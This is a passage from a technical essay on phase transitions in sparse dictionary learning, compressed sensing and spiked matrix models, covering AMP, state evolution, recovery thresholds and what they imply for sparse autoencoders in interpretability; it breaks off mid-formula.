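# Phase transitions in sparse dictionary learning and what they imply for sparse autoencoders

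## Background: sparse features, dictionaries and recovery thresholds

Sparse dictionary learning is the problem of recovering a hidden set of directions, called the dictionary, from data vectors that each mix a few of those directions. The problem first arose in models of how the visual cortex represents images and has since become a standard topic in signal processing. More recently, researchers have taken it up as a way to find the concepts that a neural network represents. Statistical physicists have calculated sharp thresholds, in the amount of data and in how sparse the mixtures are, at which recovery should become possible.

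A neural network layer with d neurons outputs a vector of d numbers for each input, called its activation. According to a widely held hypothesis, this vector is a weighted sum of directions, called features, each of which stands for some property of the input, such as being written in French. If a layer has no more features than neurons, the directions can all be perpendicular, and projecting the activation onto each one gives its weight. In superposition, a layer represents N features in fewer than N dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

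In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and rebuild them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference between overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues called the implications for large networks very unclear.

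A still smaller example, from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows why it helps if features are rarely active. Suppose two on-or-off features share a single dimension, with the first adding 1 to the activation and the second subtracting 1. A ReLU applied to the activation recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. Both readings are correct unless the two features are active together and cancel. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. But a purely linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

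Unlike in this example, the directions in a trained network are not known in advance, and their existence is a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that finding them from a collection of activations is a fairly standard dictionary learning problem. They wanted a complete list of the directions because it would help in arguing that a network contains no mechanism for some harmful behaviour. Most researchers now look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sparse combination of directions from a large set. They hope that these directions are the features.

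### The generative model

A threshold needs a precise model of the data. The one that Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) analyse in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* is

Y = FX + noise.

Each column of the d × P matrix Y is one data vector. Each column of the d × N matrix F is one feature direction. The N × P matrix X contains the codes. Each entry of X is how strongly one feature is active in one data vector, and most entries are zero.

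| Symbol | Meaning | A small example |
|---|---|---|
| d | dimension of each data vector | 100 |
| N | number of features | 200 |
| P | number of samples | 2,000 |
| α = d/N | dimensions per feature; below 1 in superposition | 0.5 |
| ρ | fraction of features active in a sample | 0.2, or 40 features |
| π = P/N | samples per feature (not the number 3.14) | 10 |
| Δ | variance of the noise on each entry of Y | 0.001 |

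Kabashima and colleagues draw the entries of F independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/N. Each entry of X is zero with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one in their worked cases. Every entry of FX then has variance ρ, so we can judge the size of the noise by comparing it with ρ. In the example above, Δ = 0.001 is half a percent of the signal variance.

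Real activations surely violate these assumptions. For example, all features in the model are equally common, whereas Elhage and colleagues guess that a language model's feature for a little-known person is active on fewer than one in a million tokens. Kabashima and colleagues concede that their assumptions probably don't hold in any realistic problem, and offer the model as a well-defined benchmark.

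### Planted dictionaries, order and sign

*Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes the usual way to study such a model, the teacher–student setting. A "teacher" draws a true F and X, computes Y, and gives a "student" only Y and some information about how F and X were drawn. The student then tries to reconstruct F and X. Physicists call the hidden solution planted, so a planted dictionary is one that the experimenter chose and can therefore use to score the answer. If the student knows the exact distributions of F, X and the noise, the setting is Bayes-optimal. Otherwise it is mismatched, as it always is for real data.

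Even a perfect student cannot recover F exactly, because swapping two columns of F and the matching two rows of X leaves the product FX unchanged, as does flipping the sign of a column and its row. With N features there are N! × 2^N equivalent answers, all equally probable given the data. Recovery therefore means recovery up to order and sign, and anyone who scores a learned dictionary has to match its columns to the true ones first. If the codes can never be negative, as in an SAE, the sign is fixed and only the order is ambiguous. Doubling a column and halving its codes also leaves FX unchanged, but the known variances remove this ambiguity.

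### Why sparsity makes the dictionary recoverable

Order and sign are harmless. A much worse ambiguity appears if the codes are Gaussian and every feature is always active, which is the model above with ρ = 1. Take one sample, y = Fx + noise, and let R be any rotation of the N-dimensional space of codes. Since RᵀR is the identity,

Fx = (FRᵀ)(Rx).

The probability density of a standard Gaussian vector depends only on its length, and a rotation preserves length. So Rx has the same distribution as x, and the dictionary FRᵀ generates the same distribution of data as F. In both cases y is Gaussian with covariance FFᵀ + ΔI, where I is the identity matrix. Even infinitely many samples would determine only FFᵀ. In the small example, FFᵀ has 5,050 distinct entries, while F has 20,000 unknown entries.

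Statisticians have long known this problem as factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameters always give different data distributions. The Gaussian model is not identifiable, and changing the estimation method cannot fix this because the problem is in the model itself.

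Sparse codes break the rotational symmetry. If only the first of two features is active in a sample, with code (3, 0), a 45-degree rotation turns the code into roughly (2.1, 2.1), in which both are active. Rotating a whole dataset of sparse codes this way makes them no longer sparse, so the rotated dictionary no longer fits the assumed distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, describe how sparse codes form streaks when one coordinate is plotted against another, and the right rotation lines the streaks up with the axes. Only rotations that swap or flip axes keep them lined up, so the order and sign ambiguities remain.

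When N = d and there is no noise, independent codes with any non-Gaussian distribution, sparse or not, determine the dictionary up to order, sign and scale. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that this fails if even two of the codes are Gaussian. When N = d, a student who has found F can invert it to get the codes. But in superposition, where N > d, infinitely many codes x satisfy Fx = y for the same y, so the student also needs a preference for sparse codes to pick out the right one.

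*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features are always active together, no method that works by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The planted model excludes this case by drawing every code independently.

### The smallest possible error

To say how well recovery can go, one needs a standard that does not depend on any particular algorithm. In the Bayes-optimal setting there is one. Bayes' rule combines the known distributions with the data into a posterior, the probability of every candidate pair (F, X) given Y:

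P(F, X | Y) ∝ P(F) P(X) P(Y | FX).

Suppose the student must estimate one entry x of the codes with a single number a. The expected squared error is the posterior average of (a − x)². Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero shows that the best estimate is the posterior mean of x. The average squared error of this estimate is the minimum mean squared error (MMSE), and no procedure can do better on average, however long it runs. Guessing zero for every entry without using the data gives an error of ρ, so the MMSE for the codes lies between 0 and ρ.

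Every dictionary is as probable as its sign-flipped version, so the posterior mean of F is zero whatever the data. Kabashima and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the student has an infinitesimal hint about the true F, enough to select one of the equivalent dictionaries but too weak to help otherwise.

The definition of the MMSE doesn't provide a practical way to compute it. In the small example, the posterior is a distribution over 420,000 unknowns, and averaging over it by brute force is infeasible. Physicists therefore compare the MMSE with the error of a fast method, usually approximate message passing (AMP), which repeatedly refines an estimate of each unknown and of its uncertainty.

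### Impossible, hard and easy regions

Zdeborová and Krzakala separate whether the data contain enough information from whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. The answers can differ, which is easiest to see by fixing α and ρ and watching the error as samples are added. The sketch below follows the shape that Kabashima and colleagues calculated for noiseless data with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

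```
error in
the codes
  high |================+- - - - - - - - -+
       |                |                 :
       |                |                 :
       |                |                 :
  zero |                +=================+===========
       +----------------+-----------------+----------->
           impossible   π*      hard      πs    easy    samples per


feature, π

  ====  smallest possible error (MMSE)
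  - -   error that AMP reaches, where it is larger
```

Below π*, even the MMSE is large. The samples don't contain enough information to recover the dictionary, so no algorithm can do it, however much computation it uses. At π* the MMSE drops to zero, and the dictionary becomes recoverable in principle. But the error of AMP stays high until a second threshold, πs, which physicists call the spinodal. The region between the two thresholds is the hard region. Beyond πs recovery is easy, meaning that a fast algorithm achieves the optimal error.

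The gap resembles supercooling, in which pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point for a long time because ice needs a seed crystal to grow from. In the hard region, the equations that describe AMP have two stable solutions, one at the truth and one that is nearly uninformative. AMP reaches the truth if it starts close enough to it, but settles in the other solution if it starts with no information.

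A true jump exists only in the limit where d, N and P all grow to infinity with their ratios fixed. In any finite dataset it becomes a steep slope, and enough noise removes it. Kabashima and colleagues expect a large class of known algorithms to fail in the "hard" region, as AMP does, but they have no proof that every efficient algorithm must fail there, and they present the thresholds themselves as conjectures.

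### Sparse autoencoders and three separate questions

An SAE is a much cruder instrument than a Bayes-optimal student. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns an activation y into codes c in a single pass, and a decoder turns the codes back into an approximation ŷ:

c = ReLU(W_enc(y − b_dec) + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec c + b_dec

Training adjusts the weight matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

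‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ|cᵢ|

averaged over the data. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, makes active codes costly, and the constant λ sets the price. The columns of W_dec are the estimated features. They have length one, since otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty by shrinking the codes and stretching the columns. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons with 8 billion samples, and tried between 512 and 131,072 estimated features.

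Bricken and colleagues described the SAE as a weak dictionary learning algorithm. Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem to find each sample's codes, whereas an SAE applies one fixed function to every sample. They preferred the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot use. That second reason is sensible, but an SAE may also miss features that the network does use.

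The fact that networks use superposition does not by itself imply that SAEs should recover the underlying features. The common expectation that they should, stated in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), conflates three questions that the planted model treats separately.

- Do the data determine the dictionary? Too few samples, codes that are not sparse enough, or features that always occur together can each make the answer no.
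- Can an efficient algorithm find the dictionary? In the hard region no known one does, although the information is there.
- Does a trained SAE find it? An SAE has a restricted encoder, an L1 penalty in place of the true distribution of the codes, and a training process that may stop at a poor solution. It could fail where AMP succeeds.

We cannot answer any of these questions from a low reconstruction error. In the Gaussian case above, F and every rotated copy of it reconstruct the data equally well, and Shi and colleagues point out more generally that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to distinguish between explanations of the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore sets a stricter ideal, in which an SAE with as many codes as there are true features should reproduce the value of every feature. We can only check this when we know the true features, which for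 now means using planted data.

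## Recovering sparse codes when the dictionary is known

Finding the codes is much easier for a student who already has the true dictionary F. Signal-processing researchers call this problem compressed sensing, and they study it because it lets a scanner or camera rebuild a sparse image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Here the measurements are the d entries of one data vector, y = Fx + noise, and the unknowns are the N codes in x. Each sample is a separate problem, so the difficulty depends only on α, ρ and the noise, not on the number of samples. The thresholds for this problem also limit dictionary learning, since not knowing F cannot make the codes easier to find.

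### Three decoders and their limits

Suppose the small example, with 200 features in 100 dimensions, has no noise and K active features. One could guess which K features are active and check whether the 100 equations have a solution in those K unknowns. If K is below 100, there are more equations than unknowns, so a wrong guess almost never has a solution. Trying every guess therefore finds the codes whenever ρ < α, as Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011) explain in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing*. This is hopeless in practice, because with 40 active features there are about 10^42 guesses.

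Bayes-optimal inference has the same limit of ρ < α and is just as impractical. Krzakala and colleagues showed that, without noise, it reaches this limit even if the student assumes the wrong distribution for the active codes.

The standard practical method is L1 minimisation, which picks the vector x with the smallest Σ|xᵢ| among all those that satisfy Fx = y. Linear programming can find this vector efficiently, and it is usually the true code if that code is sparse enough. For random Gaussian dictionaries, the boundary between success and failure is sharp in the limit of large d and N, and is called the Donoho–Tanner transition. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) gives a fairly simple formula for it. The third decoder is AMP with the correct distribution of the codes built in, which is fast and does better than L1. The table compares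 the limits at α = 0.5.

| Decoder | Largest ρ | Active features, out of 200 in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| L1, codes of either sign | 0.193 | 38 |
| L1, codes known to be non-negative | 0.279 | 55 |
| Bayes-optimal AMP, Gaussian active codes | 0.317 | 63 |
| Bayes-optimal inference, unlimited computation | 0.5 | 99 |

The small example has 40 active features. It lies just outside the range of L1 minimisation, even for a student who knows the dictionary perfectly, and well inside the range of AMP. (With only 100 dimensions the thresholds are gradual, so L1 would still succeed on some samples.)

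### The AMP iteration

Scale the columns of F to length one. A natural first estimate of code i is the inner product of y with that feature's direction fᵢ. Without noise this equals

fᵢ·y = xᵢ + Σⱼ (fᵢ·fⱼ) xⱼ, summing over j ≠ i.

The sum is interference from the other active features. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product with variance of about 1/d, so the interference behaves like Gaussian noise of variance ρ/α. In the example this is 0.4, while the active codes themselves have variance one. Since most codes are zero, we can remove some of the interference with a denoiser η, a function that pulls small values towards zero. The cleaned-up estimate predicts part of y, and the part that it fails to predict contains less interference than before. Donoho and colleagues turned this idea into the following iteration, which starts from x⁰ = 0 and z⁰ = y:

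rᵗ = xᵗ + Fᵀzᵗ

xᵗ⁺¹ = η(rᵗ)

zᵗ = y − Fxᵗ + (1/α) ⟨η′(rᵗ⁻¹)⟩ zᵗ⁻¹

Here η acts on each code separately, η′ is its slope, and the angle brackets denote an average over the N codes. The vector z is the residual, the part of y still unexplained.

Without the last term in the third line, this is iterative soft thresholding, an older method. After the first step of that method, the estimate x depends on F, so the remaining interference no longer behaves like fresh noise. The last term, which physicists call the Onsager term, corrects for this.

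Zdeborová and Krzakala derive the term from belief propagation, which compares each measurement with a prediction made without it. Leaving out measurement μ changes the estimate of code i by about −F_μi η′ᵢ z_μ. Multiplying this change by F_μi and summing over the N codes gives the change in the prediction for measurement μ. Since each F_μi² averages 1/d, the prediction changes by −(N/d)⟨η′⟩z_μ. Subtracting the adjusted prediction from y therefore adds (N/d)⟨η′⟩z_μ to the residual, which is the extra term.

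The correction takes little computation. If η is a soft threshold, its slope is one for every code that survives and zero for the rest, so the iteration adds back a fraction of the previous residual equal to the number of surviving codes divided by the number of dimensions. With 40 surviving codes in 100 dimensions, that fraction is 0.4. A companion paper, also titled *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009), tested the iteration with and without the correction, called the Onsager term, on 200 random problems at each setting. AMP, which includes the term, succeeded almost exactly up to the predicted boundary, and the iteration without it did substantially worse.

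### State evolution

With the Onsager term in place, each entry of rᵗ behaves like the true code plus independent Gaussian noise. The whole algorithm then reduces to one number, the mean squared error E of the current estimate. The noise in r has variance

τ² = (Δ + E) / α,

and the error after the next step is

E_new = average of [η(X + τZ) − X]²,

where X is a random code and Z is a standard Gaussian. This recursion is state evolution. The paper *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) contains a proof that it becomes exact for Gaussian matrices as d and N grow. The theorem covers any fixed number of steps, as Malik and Hassibi (2026) state in *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem*. In simulations with 15,000 codes, Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing*, found excellent agreement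 with the prediction, both for Gaussian matrices and for matrices with entries of ±1.

We can now watch AMP succeed and fail. The next table applies the recursion with the Bayes-optimal denoiser at α = 0.5, without noise.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.176 | about 0.13 |

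At ρ = 0.2, the first step removes only about half the error, and repeating it removes the rest. This matters for one-pass encoders such as an SAE's, which cannot repeat the step. At ρ = 0.4, the iteration stalls, even though the data determine the codes exactly. The sketch below (not to scale) shows why by plotting how much one step changes the error.

```
   ρ = 0.2                        ρ = 0.4

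   change in                      change in
   error                          error
     |                              |     . . .
     |                              |   .       .
   0 *--------------> error       0 *-o-----------*--------> error
     | .                            |               .
     |    .                         |                  .
     |       .                      |                     .
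     |          . start             |                        . start

   *  stable fixed point     o  unstable fixed point
```

The error falls wherever the curve is below zero. At ρ = 0.2 the curve is below zero everywhere, so AMP converges to the true code. At ρ = 0.4 it crosses zero at an error of about 0.13, and AMP stops there when it starts from a larger error. The true code is still a stable fixed point, but AMP reaches it only if the initial error is below roughly 0.001. As ρ increases from 0.2, the hump in the curve rises until it touches zero at the spinodal, ρ ≈ 0.317.

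The same thing happens if we fix the sparsity and remove dimensions. For ρ = 0.4, Krzakala and colleagues found that recovery is possible in principle down to α = 0.4, while AMP needs about 0.59 and L1 about 0.75. With 80 active features out of 200, these thresholds correspond to 80, about 118 and about 150 dimensions.

### Why the denoiser matters

L1 minimisation corresponds to running AMP with a soft threshold, which sets values smaller than θ to zero and moves all other values towards zero by θ. The Bayes-optimal denoiser is the posterior mean instead. If active codes are Gaussian with variance one, it is

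η(r) = p(r) · r / (1 + τ²),

where p(r) is the probability, given r, that the feature is active. By Bayes' rule,

p(r) = ρ G(r; 1 + τ²) / [ρ G(r; 1 + τ²) + (1 − ρ) G(r; τ²)],

with G(r; v) the density at r of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. Suppose τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2. The posterior mean turns an input of 1.0 into 0.96 and an input of 0.3 into 0.04. A soft threshold with θ = 0.88τ, about the best setting for α = 0.5, turns them into 0.82 and 0.12. It shrinks the clear signal too much and the probable noise too little.

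These errors are enough to explain the Donoho–Tanner transition. Near the end of a successful run τ is tiny and nearly all active codes stand far above the noise. Write q = θ/τ for the threshold in units of the noise. Each active code then has a squared error of (1 + q²)τ², where the 1 is noise and the q² is shrinkage. Each inactive code contributes 2g(q)τ² on average, because noise sometimes carries it past the threshold. Here

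g(q) = (1 + q²)Φ(−q) − qφ(q),

with Φ and φ the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. Since τ² = E/α, the error keeps shrinking only if

ρ(1 + q²) + 2(1 − ρ)g(q) < α.

Minimizing the left side over q gives the formula of Donoho and colleagues, which they found to match the Donoho–Tanner boundary to numerical precision. At α = 0.5, the limit is ρ = 0.193. Noise on the active codes then contributes 0.193 to the left side, shrinkage 0.149 and inactive codes 0.158, which add up to α. *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) extends this link to other denoisers. It proves, assuming state evolution holds, that the boundary lies where α equals the denoiser's worst-case error.

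For the posterior mean, shrinkage and false alarms both become negligible as τ goes to zero. The left side then reduces to ρ, so the truth remains a stable fixed point up to ρ = α. AMP fails earlier only because of the other fixed point, and its error jumps when it fails. For L1, the fixed point at zero instead becomes unstable, and the error grows continuously from zero.

An important advantage of L1, though, is that its boundary does not depend on the distribution of the active codes, whereas AMP's does. When Krzakala and colleagues ran AMP with a Gaussian assumption on codes that were actually +1 or −1, it barely improved on L1, even though it updated its estimates of ρ and of the mean and variance of the active codes as it ran. When the active codes really were Gaussian, AMP reached the same threshold whether it learned these three numbers or was given them from the start. Soft thresholding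 is a sensible choice when we know only that the codes are sparse. According to *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, it is the best denoiser for AMP against the worst-case sparse vector.

### Non-negative codes

If the true codes are known to be non-negative, like those of an SAE, the decoder can set every negative value to zero, so only positive noise can produce a false alarm. In the condition above, 2g(q) becomes g(q), and the limit at α = 0.5 rises from 0.193 to 0.279, which allows 45% more active features with no extra computation.

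The gain shrinks as superposition increases. Donoho and colleagues note that for small α both limits approach the same value, 1/(2 log(1/α)) active features per dimension. With 100 features per dimension, their formula gives 0.107 for signed codes and 0.123 for non-negative ones, a gain of about 15%.

### Noise and shrinkage

Noise makes exact recovery impossible, but the phase transition persists when the noise is small. At ρ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.0001, Krzakala and colleagues found a range of α in which AMP stops at a much larger error than the optimal one. They located this range using the free entropy, a function of E whose peaks are the fixed points of AMP. The highest peak gives the MMSE. When there are two peaks, AMP settles on the one with the larger error, even if the other peak is higher.

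More noise merges the peaks. Above Δ ≈ 0.00078 there is no sharp transition at any sparsity, and AMP always reaches the optimal error, although that error may be large. This threshold is very low. It is about 0.2% of the signal variance at ρ = 0.4, and is below the Δ = 0.001 used in the small example. So with a known dictionary, the hard region exists only when the model explains the data almost perfectly.

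For L1, noise also makes the shrinkage permanent. In noiseless recovery the threshold falls to zero along with the error, so the final codes are exact. With noise, one normally minimises

½‖y − Fx‖² + λ Σ|xᵢ|

instead, a method known as the LASSO, and λ stays fixed. The equations of Malik and Hassibi imply that the solution behaves like a soft threshold applied to the true codes plus Gaussian noise, with

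θ = λ / (1 − n/d),

where n is the number of non-zero codes in the solution. With n = 40 and d = 100, clearly active codes come out too small by about 1.67λ on average, which is more than the penalty alone would suggest. Lowering λ reduces this bias but lets through more false alarms. The loss of an L1-trained SAE contains the same kind of penalty and faces the same trade-off.

### Choosing the dictionary to help the decoder

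In compressed sensing, engineers can close the gap between AMP and the optimum because they design F themselves. Krzakala and colleagues did this with an idea from crystal growth, in which a crystal spreads outward from a small seed. They divided the codes and the measurements into the same number of groups, and made each group of measurements depend mainly on the corresponding group of codes and its neighbours. They gave the first group enough extra measurements for AMP to solve it on its own. Once AMP has recovered those codes, it can subtract their interference from the measurements they share with the next group. That makes the next group solvable too, and the process repeats through the remaining groups.

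The seed adds few measurements overall. For ρ = 0.4, they gave the first group 0.7 measurements per code, safely above the usual threshold of 0.59. With 20 groups, and the others near the limit of 0.4, this raises the average by only about 0.015. In their simulations with 20 groups, AMP succeeded close to the limit ρ = α, even for the ±1 codes, where the Gaussian assumption was wrong. It got closer to the limit as N grew. Zdeborová and Krzakala report that a rigorous proof soon followed for the case where the distribution of the active codes is known.

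Krzakala and colleagues point out that seeding does not help L1 recovery, because L1 has no second fixed point where the algorithm could get stuck. The limit on L1 recovery comes from the L1 norm itself.

Seeding also doesn't help anyone who wants to read a network's features, because training has already fixed their directions. A researcher who records the activations cannot rearrange the directions into groups or add dimensions to a few chosen features. Zdeborová and Krzakala write that when such changes are impossible, the barrier is conjectured to hold for every polynomial-time algorithm.

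### When almost every feature is inactive

So far ρ has been a fixed fraction, so doubling the number of features doubles the number that are active. This is probably the wrong limit for a language model, which may have millions of features with only a small number active on any token. A closer match is sublinear sparsity, in which the number of active features K grows more slowly than N, for instance as √N. *Generalized Orthogonal Approximate Message-Passing for Sublinear Sparsity* (Takeuchi, 2025) reviews results for this regime, where the number of dimensions needed is proportional to K log(N/K), with a constant that depends on the noise. Adding features that are almost never active therefore requires few extra dimensions, because N enters only through the logarithm.

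Recovering 100 active features out of a million requires about 1,300 dimensions, according to the L1 formula of Donoho and colleagues. Language models have layers at least this wide, so the number of features alone would not prevent recovery with a known dictionary of random directions.

Thresholds still occur in this regime and can be even more abrupt. Takeuchi cites earlier work proving an "all-or-nothing" effect for AMP with the correct distribution, in which recovery becomes error-free if and only if the ratio of d to K log(N/K) exceeds a critical value. Takeuchi's own result for noisy linear measurements requires the active codes to stay away from zero, so it doesn't cover features that are often only faintly active.

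The assumption of random directions may be the larger problem, because AMP often fails to converge when F is not a Gaussian random matrix. Zdeborová and Krzakala list several partial remedies, such as averaging each new estimate with the old one or updating the codes one at a time. Takeuchi changes the Onsager term so that it is valid for any orthogonally invariant matrix, one whose statistics do not change under rotation. The best threshold over all such matrices equals that of AMP with a Gaussian matrix. In simulations the new algorithm clearly outperformed AMP on ill-conditioned matrices, which stretch some directions far more than others. But the feature directions of a trained network may not be orthogonally invariant either, and L1 minimisation has guarantees for a much wider class of matrices.

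## Proved transitions for a small number of hidden directions

Now suppose that the student does not know the dictionary, but that the data contain only one feature. With N = 1, the generative model becomes

Y = f xᵀ + noise,

where f is the unknown direction and x lists its code in each of the P samples. Every data vector is a noisy multiple of the same direction. Statisticians call this the spiked Wishart model. Recovering f or x from it is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), or of sparse PCA if most entries of a hidden vector are zero. For this small problem, mathematicians have proved much of what physicists predicted.

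Most of the theory concerns a symmetric relative with one hidden vector instead of two, the spiked Wigner model:

Y = x xᵀ/√n + √Δ Z.

Here x has n independent entries, and Z is a symmetric matrix of standard Gaussian noise. The factor 1/√n makes each entry of the signal much smaller than the noise on it, but Y has about n²/2 separate entries and x has only n. Let v be the average squared entry of x. If a fraction ρ of the entries are active, with variance one, then v = ρ. Since x and −x produce the same data, theorists usually measure the error on xxᵀ.

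### The eigenvalue transition

PCA estimates x by the eigenvector of Y with the largest eigenvalue. To see when this works, divide Y by √n. The eigenvalues of the noise then fill a semicircle-shaped histogram from −2√Δ to 2√Δ, and the signal adds the matrix v uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along x. Any eigenvalue μ outside the histogram has to satisfy

v G(μ) = 1,

where G(μ) is the average of 1/(μ − e) over the noise eigenvalues e. For the semicircle, G solves ΔG² − μG + 1 = 0, and substituting G = 1/v gives

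μ = v + Δ/v.

But to the right of the histogram, G never exceeds 1/√Δ, its value at the edge, so the extra eigenvalue exists only if Δ < v². *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2016) collects results from random matrix theory showing that the squared correlation between its eigenvector and x is then 1 − Δ/v². If Δ > v², the correlation vanishes as n grows, and PCA gives no useful estimate of x.

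Researchers call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Their paper *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) studies data whose variance is one in all but a few directions. A direction with a larger variance produces a separate eigenvalue in the sample covariance only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/P). They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Later work proved such transitions under much weaker assumptions.

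The threshold shows how expensive rare features are. Take a feature with a direction of length one, active in a fraction ρ of samples with variance one, against noise of variance Δ. PCA detects it only if

P > d (Δ/ρ)².

With d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this requires 100,000 samples. A feature ten times rarer requires 10 million.

### The smallest possible error

PCA uses only the fact that the signal has rank one. A Bayes-optimal student also knows how the entries of x are distributed, and may do better. Physicists calculated how much better with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique for averaging over random data. Their formula gives the mutual information, which measures how much Y reduces the student's uncertainty about x:

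I(x; Y)/n → minimum over q of [ (v − q)²/(4Δ) + i(q/Δ) ].

Here i(γ) is the mutual information between a single entry of x and one noisy reading of it, √γ x + Z. The formula reduces a problem with n interdependent unknowns to one with a single unknown and a minimisation over one number, q. This number is the overlap, the average product of the true entries and their estimates. The MMSE for the matrix xxᵀ is v² − q*², where q* is the minimising value of q.

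The derivative of i(γ) is half of mmse(γ), the smallest mean squared error for the single reading. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero then gives

q = v − mmse(q/Δ).

State evolution for AMP has the same fixed points. One curve therefore determines both errors, as it does when the dictionary is known. Its lowest minimum gives the MMSE, and the first minimum AMP reaches, starting from little or no overlap, gives AMP's error.

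If the entries of x are Gaussian, the equation has the solution q = v − Δ/v whenever Δ < v². This corresponds exactly to the correlation that PCA achieves, so PCA is optimal. If the entries are +1 or −1, Lelarge and Miolane show that PCA starts to work at the same noise level as the optimal estimator but never reaches the optimal error, because it does not use the restriction to two values.

### Proofs of the formula

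One half of the proof uses interpolation, a technique that the physicist Francesco Guerra introduced for magnetic models. The proof gradually turns the matrix problem into n separate single-entry problems and shows that the information changes in only one direction along the way. The true mutual information is therefore never larger than the value given by the formula.

The other half is harder. Deshpande and Montanari (2014), in *Information-theoretically Optimal Sparse PCA*, found an elegant argument for the case where each entry of x is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. The information per entry grows with 1/Δ at a rate of one quarter of the matrix MMSE. As the noise vanishes, Y reveals x completely, and the information per entry reaches the entropy

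h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

So the area under the MMSE curve, plotted against 1/Δ, is at least 4h(ρ). AMP's error is never below the MMSE, but the area under AMP's curve is exactly 4h(ρ) whenever the fixed-point equation has a single solution at every noise level. In that case the two curves must coincide, which proves that the formula is correct and that AMP is optimal.

When the equation has several solutions, AMP can get stuck, and the area under its curve is too large for this argument to work. Barbier, Dia and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation*, avoided this by using spatial coupling, the same idea as seeding in compressed sensing. They linked many copies of the problem in a chain where AMP reaches the optimum, and proved that the chain has the same mutual information per unknown as the original problem. Their theorem requires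 entries with finitely many possible values and a curve with at most three stationary points.

Lelarge and Miolane removed both restrictions without analysing AMP. Their result holds for any distribution with a finite second moment and any fixed number of hidden vectors. They used a cavity argument, which adds one unknown to a system of n and computes how the information changes. To keep the unknowns from being strongly correlated, they revealed a small fraction of x to the student and showed that doing so does not affect the limit.

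### Sparse vectors and the hard range

For on-off entries, the equation has a single solution at every noise level if the density ρ is high enough. Deshpande and Montanari put the critical density at about 0.05, and later calculations refined this to 0.041. Above the critical density, AMP is optimal at every noise level. Deshpande and Montanari also stated a version of this result for the spiked Wishart model with a Gaussian direction and on-off codes, which is dictionary learning with one feature. That version also applies at densities above roughly 0.05, but they left its proof to a longer paper.

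Below the critical density there is a hard range, but it is narrow for on-off entries. Barbier and colleagues plotted the curve for ρ = 0.02. At Δ = 0.0008 it has one minimum and AMP is optimal, even though PCA already fails at Δ = 0.0004. At Δ = 0.0012 there are two minima, and AMP gets stuck at the one with the larger error. By Δ = 0.00125 that minimum is the lower of the two, so even the optimal error is large.

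The range is wider when the entries average to zero. In *Phase Transitions in Sparse PCA*, Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2015) calculated the thresholds for Gaussian active entries at ρ = 0.1. A good estimate exists for Δ up to 0.0153, but AMP finds it only below ρ² = 0.0100, which is also the threshold for PCA. An AMP run with n = 20,000 agreed closely with the prediction.

The average of x's entries affects whether AMP can get started. If it is positive, a vector of all ones is already correlated with x, and AMP can improve on it. If it is zero, that vector provides no initial correlation, and zero overlap is a fixed point. Researchers who want a guarantee therefore start AMP from the top eigenvector. But *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model* (2026) points out that this eigenvector doesn't help below the BBP threshold, so the guarantees do not extend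 there.

Non-negative codes, like those of an SAE, provide the same kind of hint if there is only one feature, because the average data vector points along f. With thousands of features, the average is a sum of all the directions, weighted by how strongly and how often each is active, so it is little help in finding any single one.

Sparser vectors have a relatively wider hard range. Suppose the active entries are +1 or −1 and ρ is small. At zero overlap the bracket in the replica formula equals ρ²/(4Δ), and at full overlap it is close to the entropy of an entry, roughly ρ log(1/ρ). Equating the two puts the limit of recovery near

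Δ = ρ / (4 log(1/ρ)),

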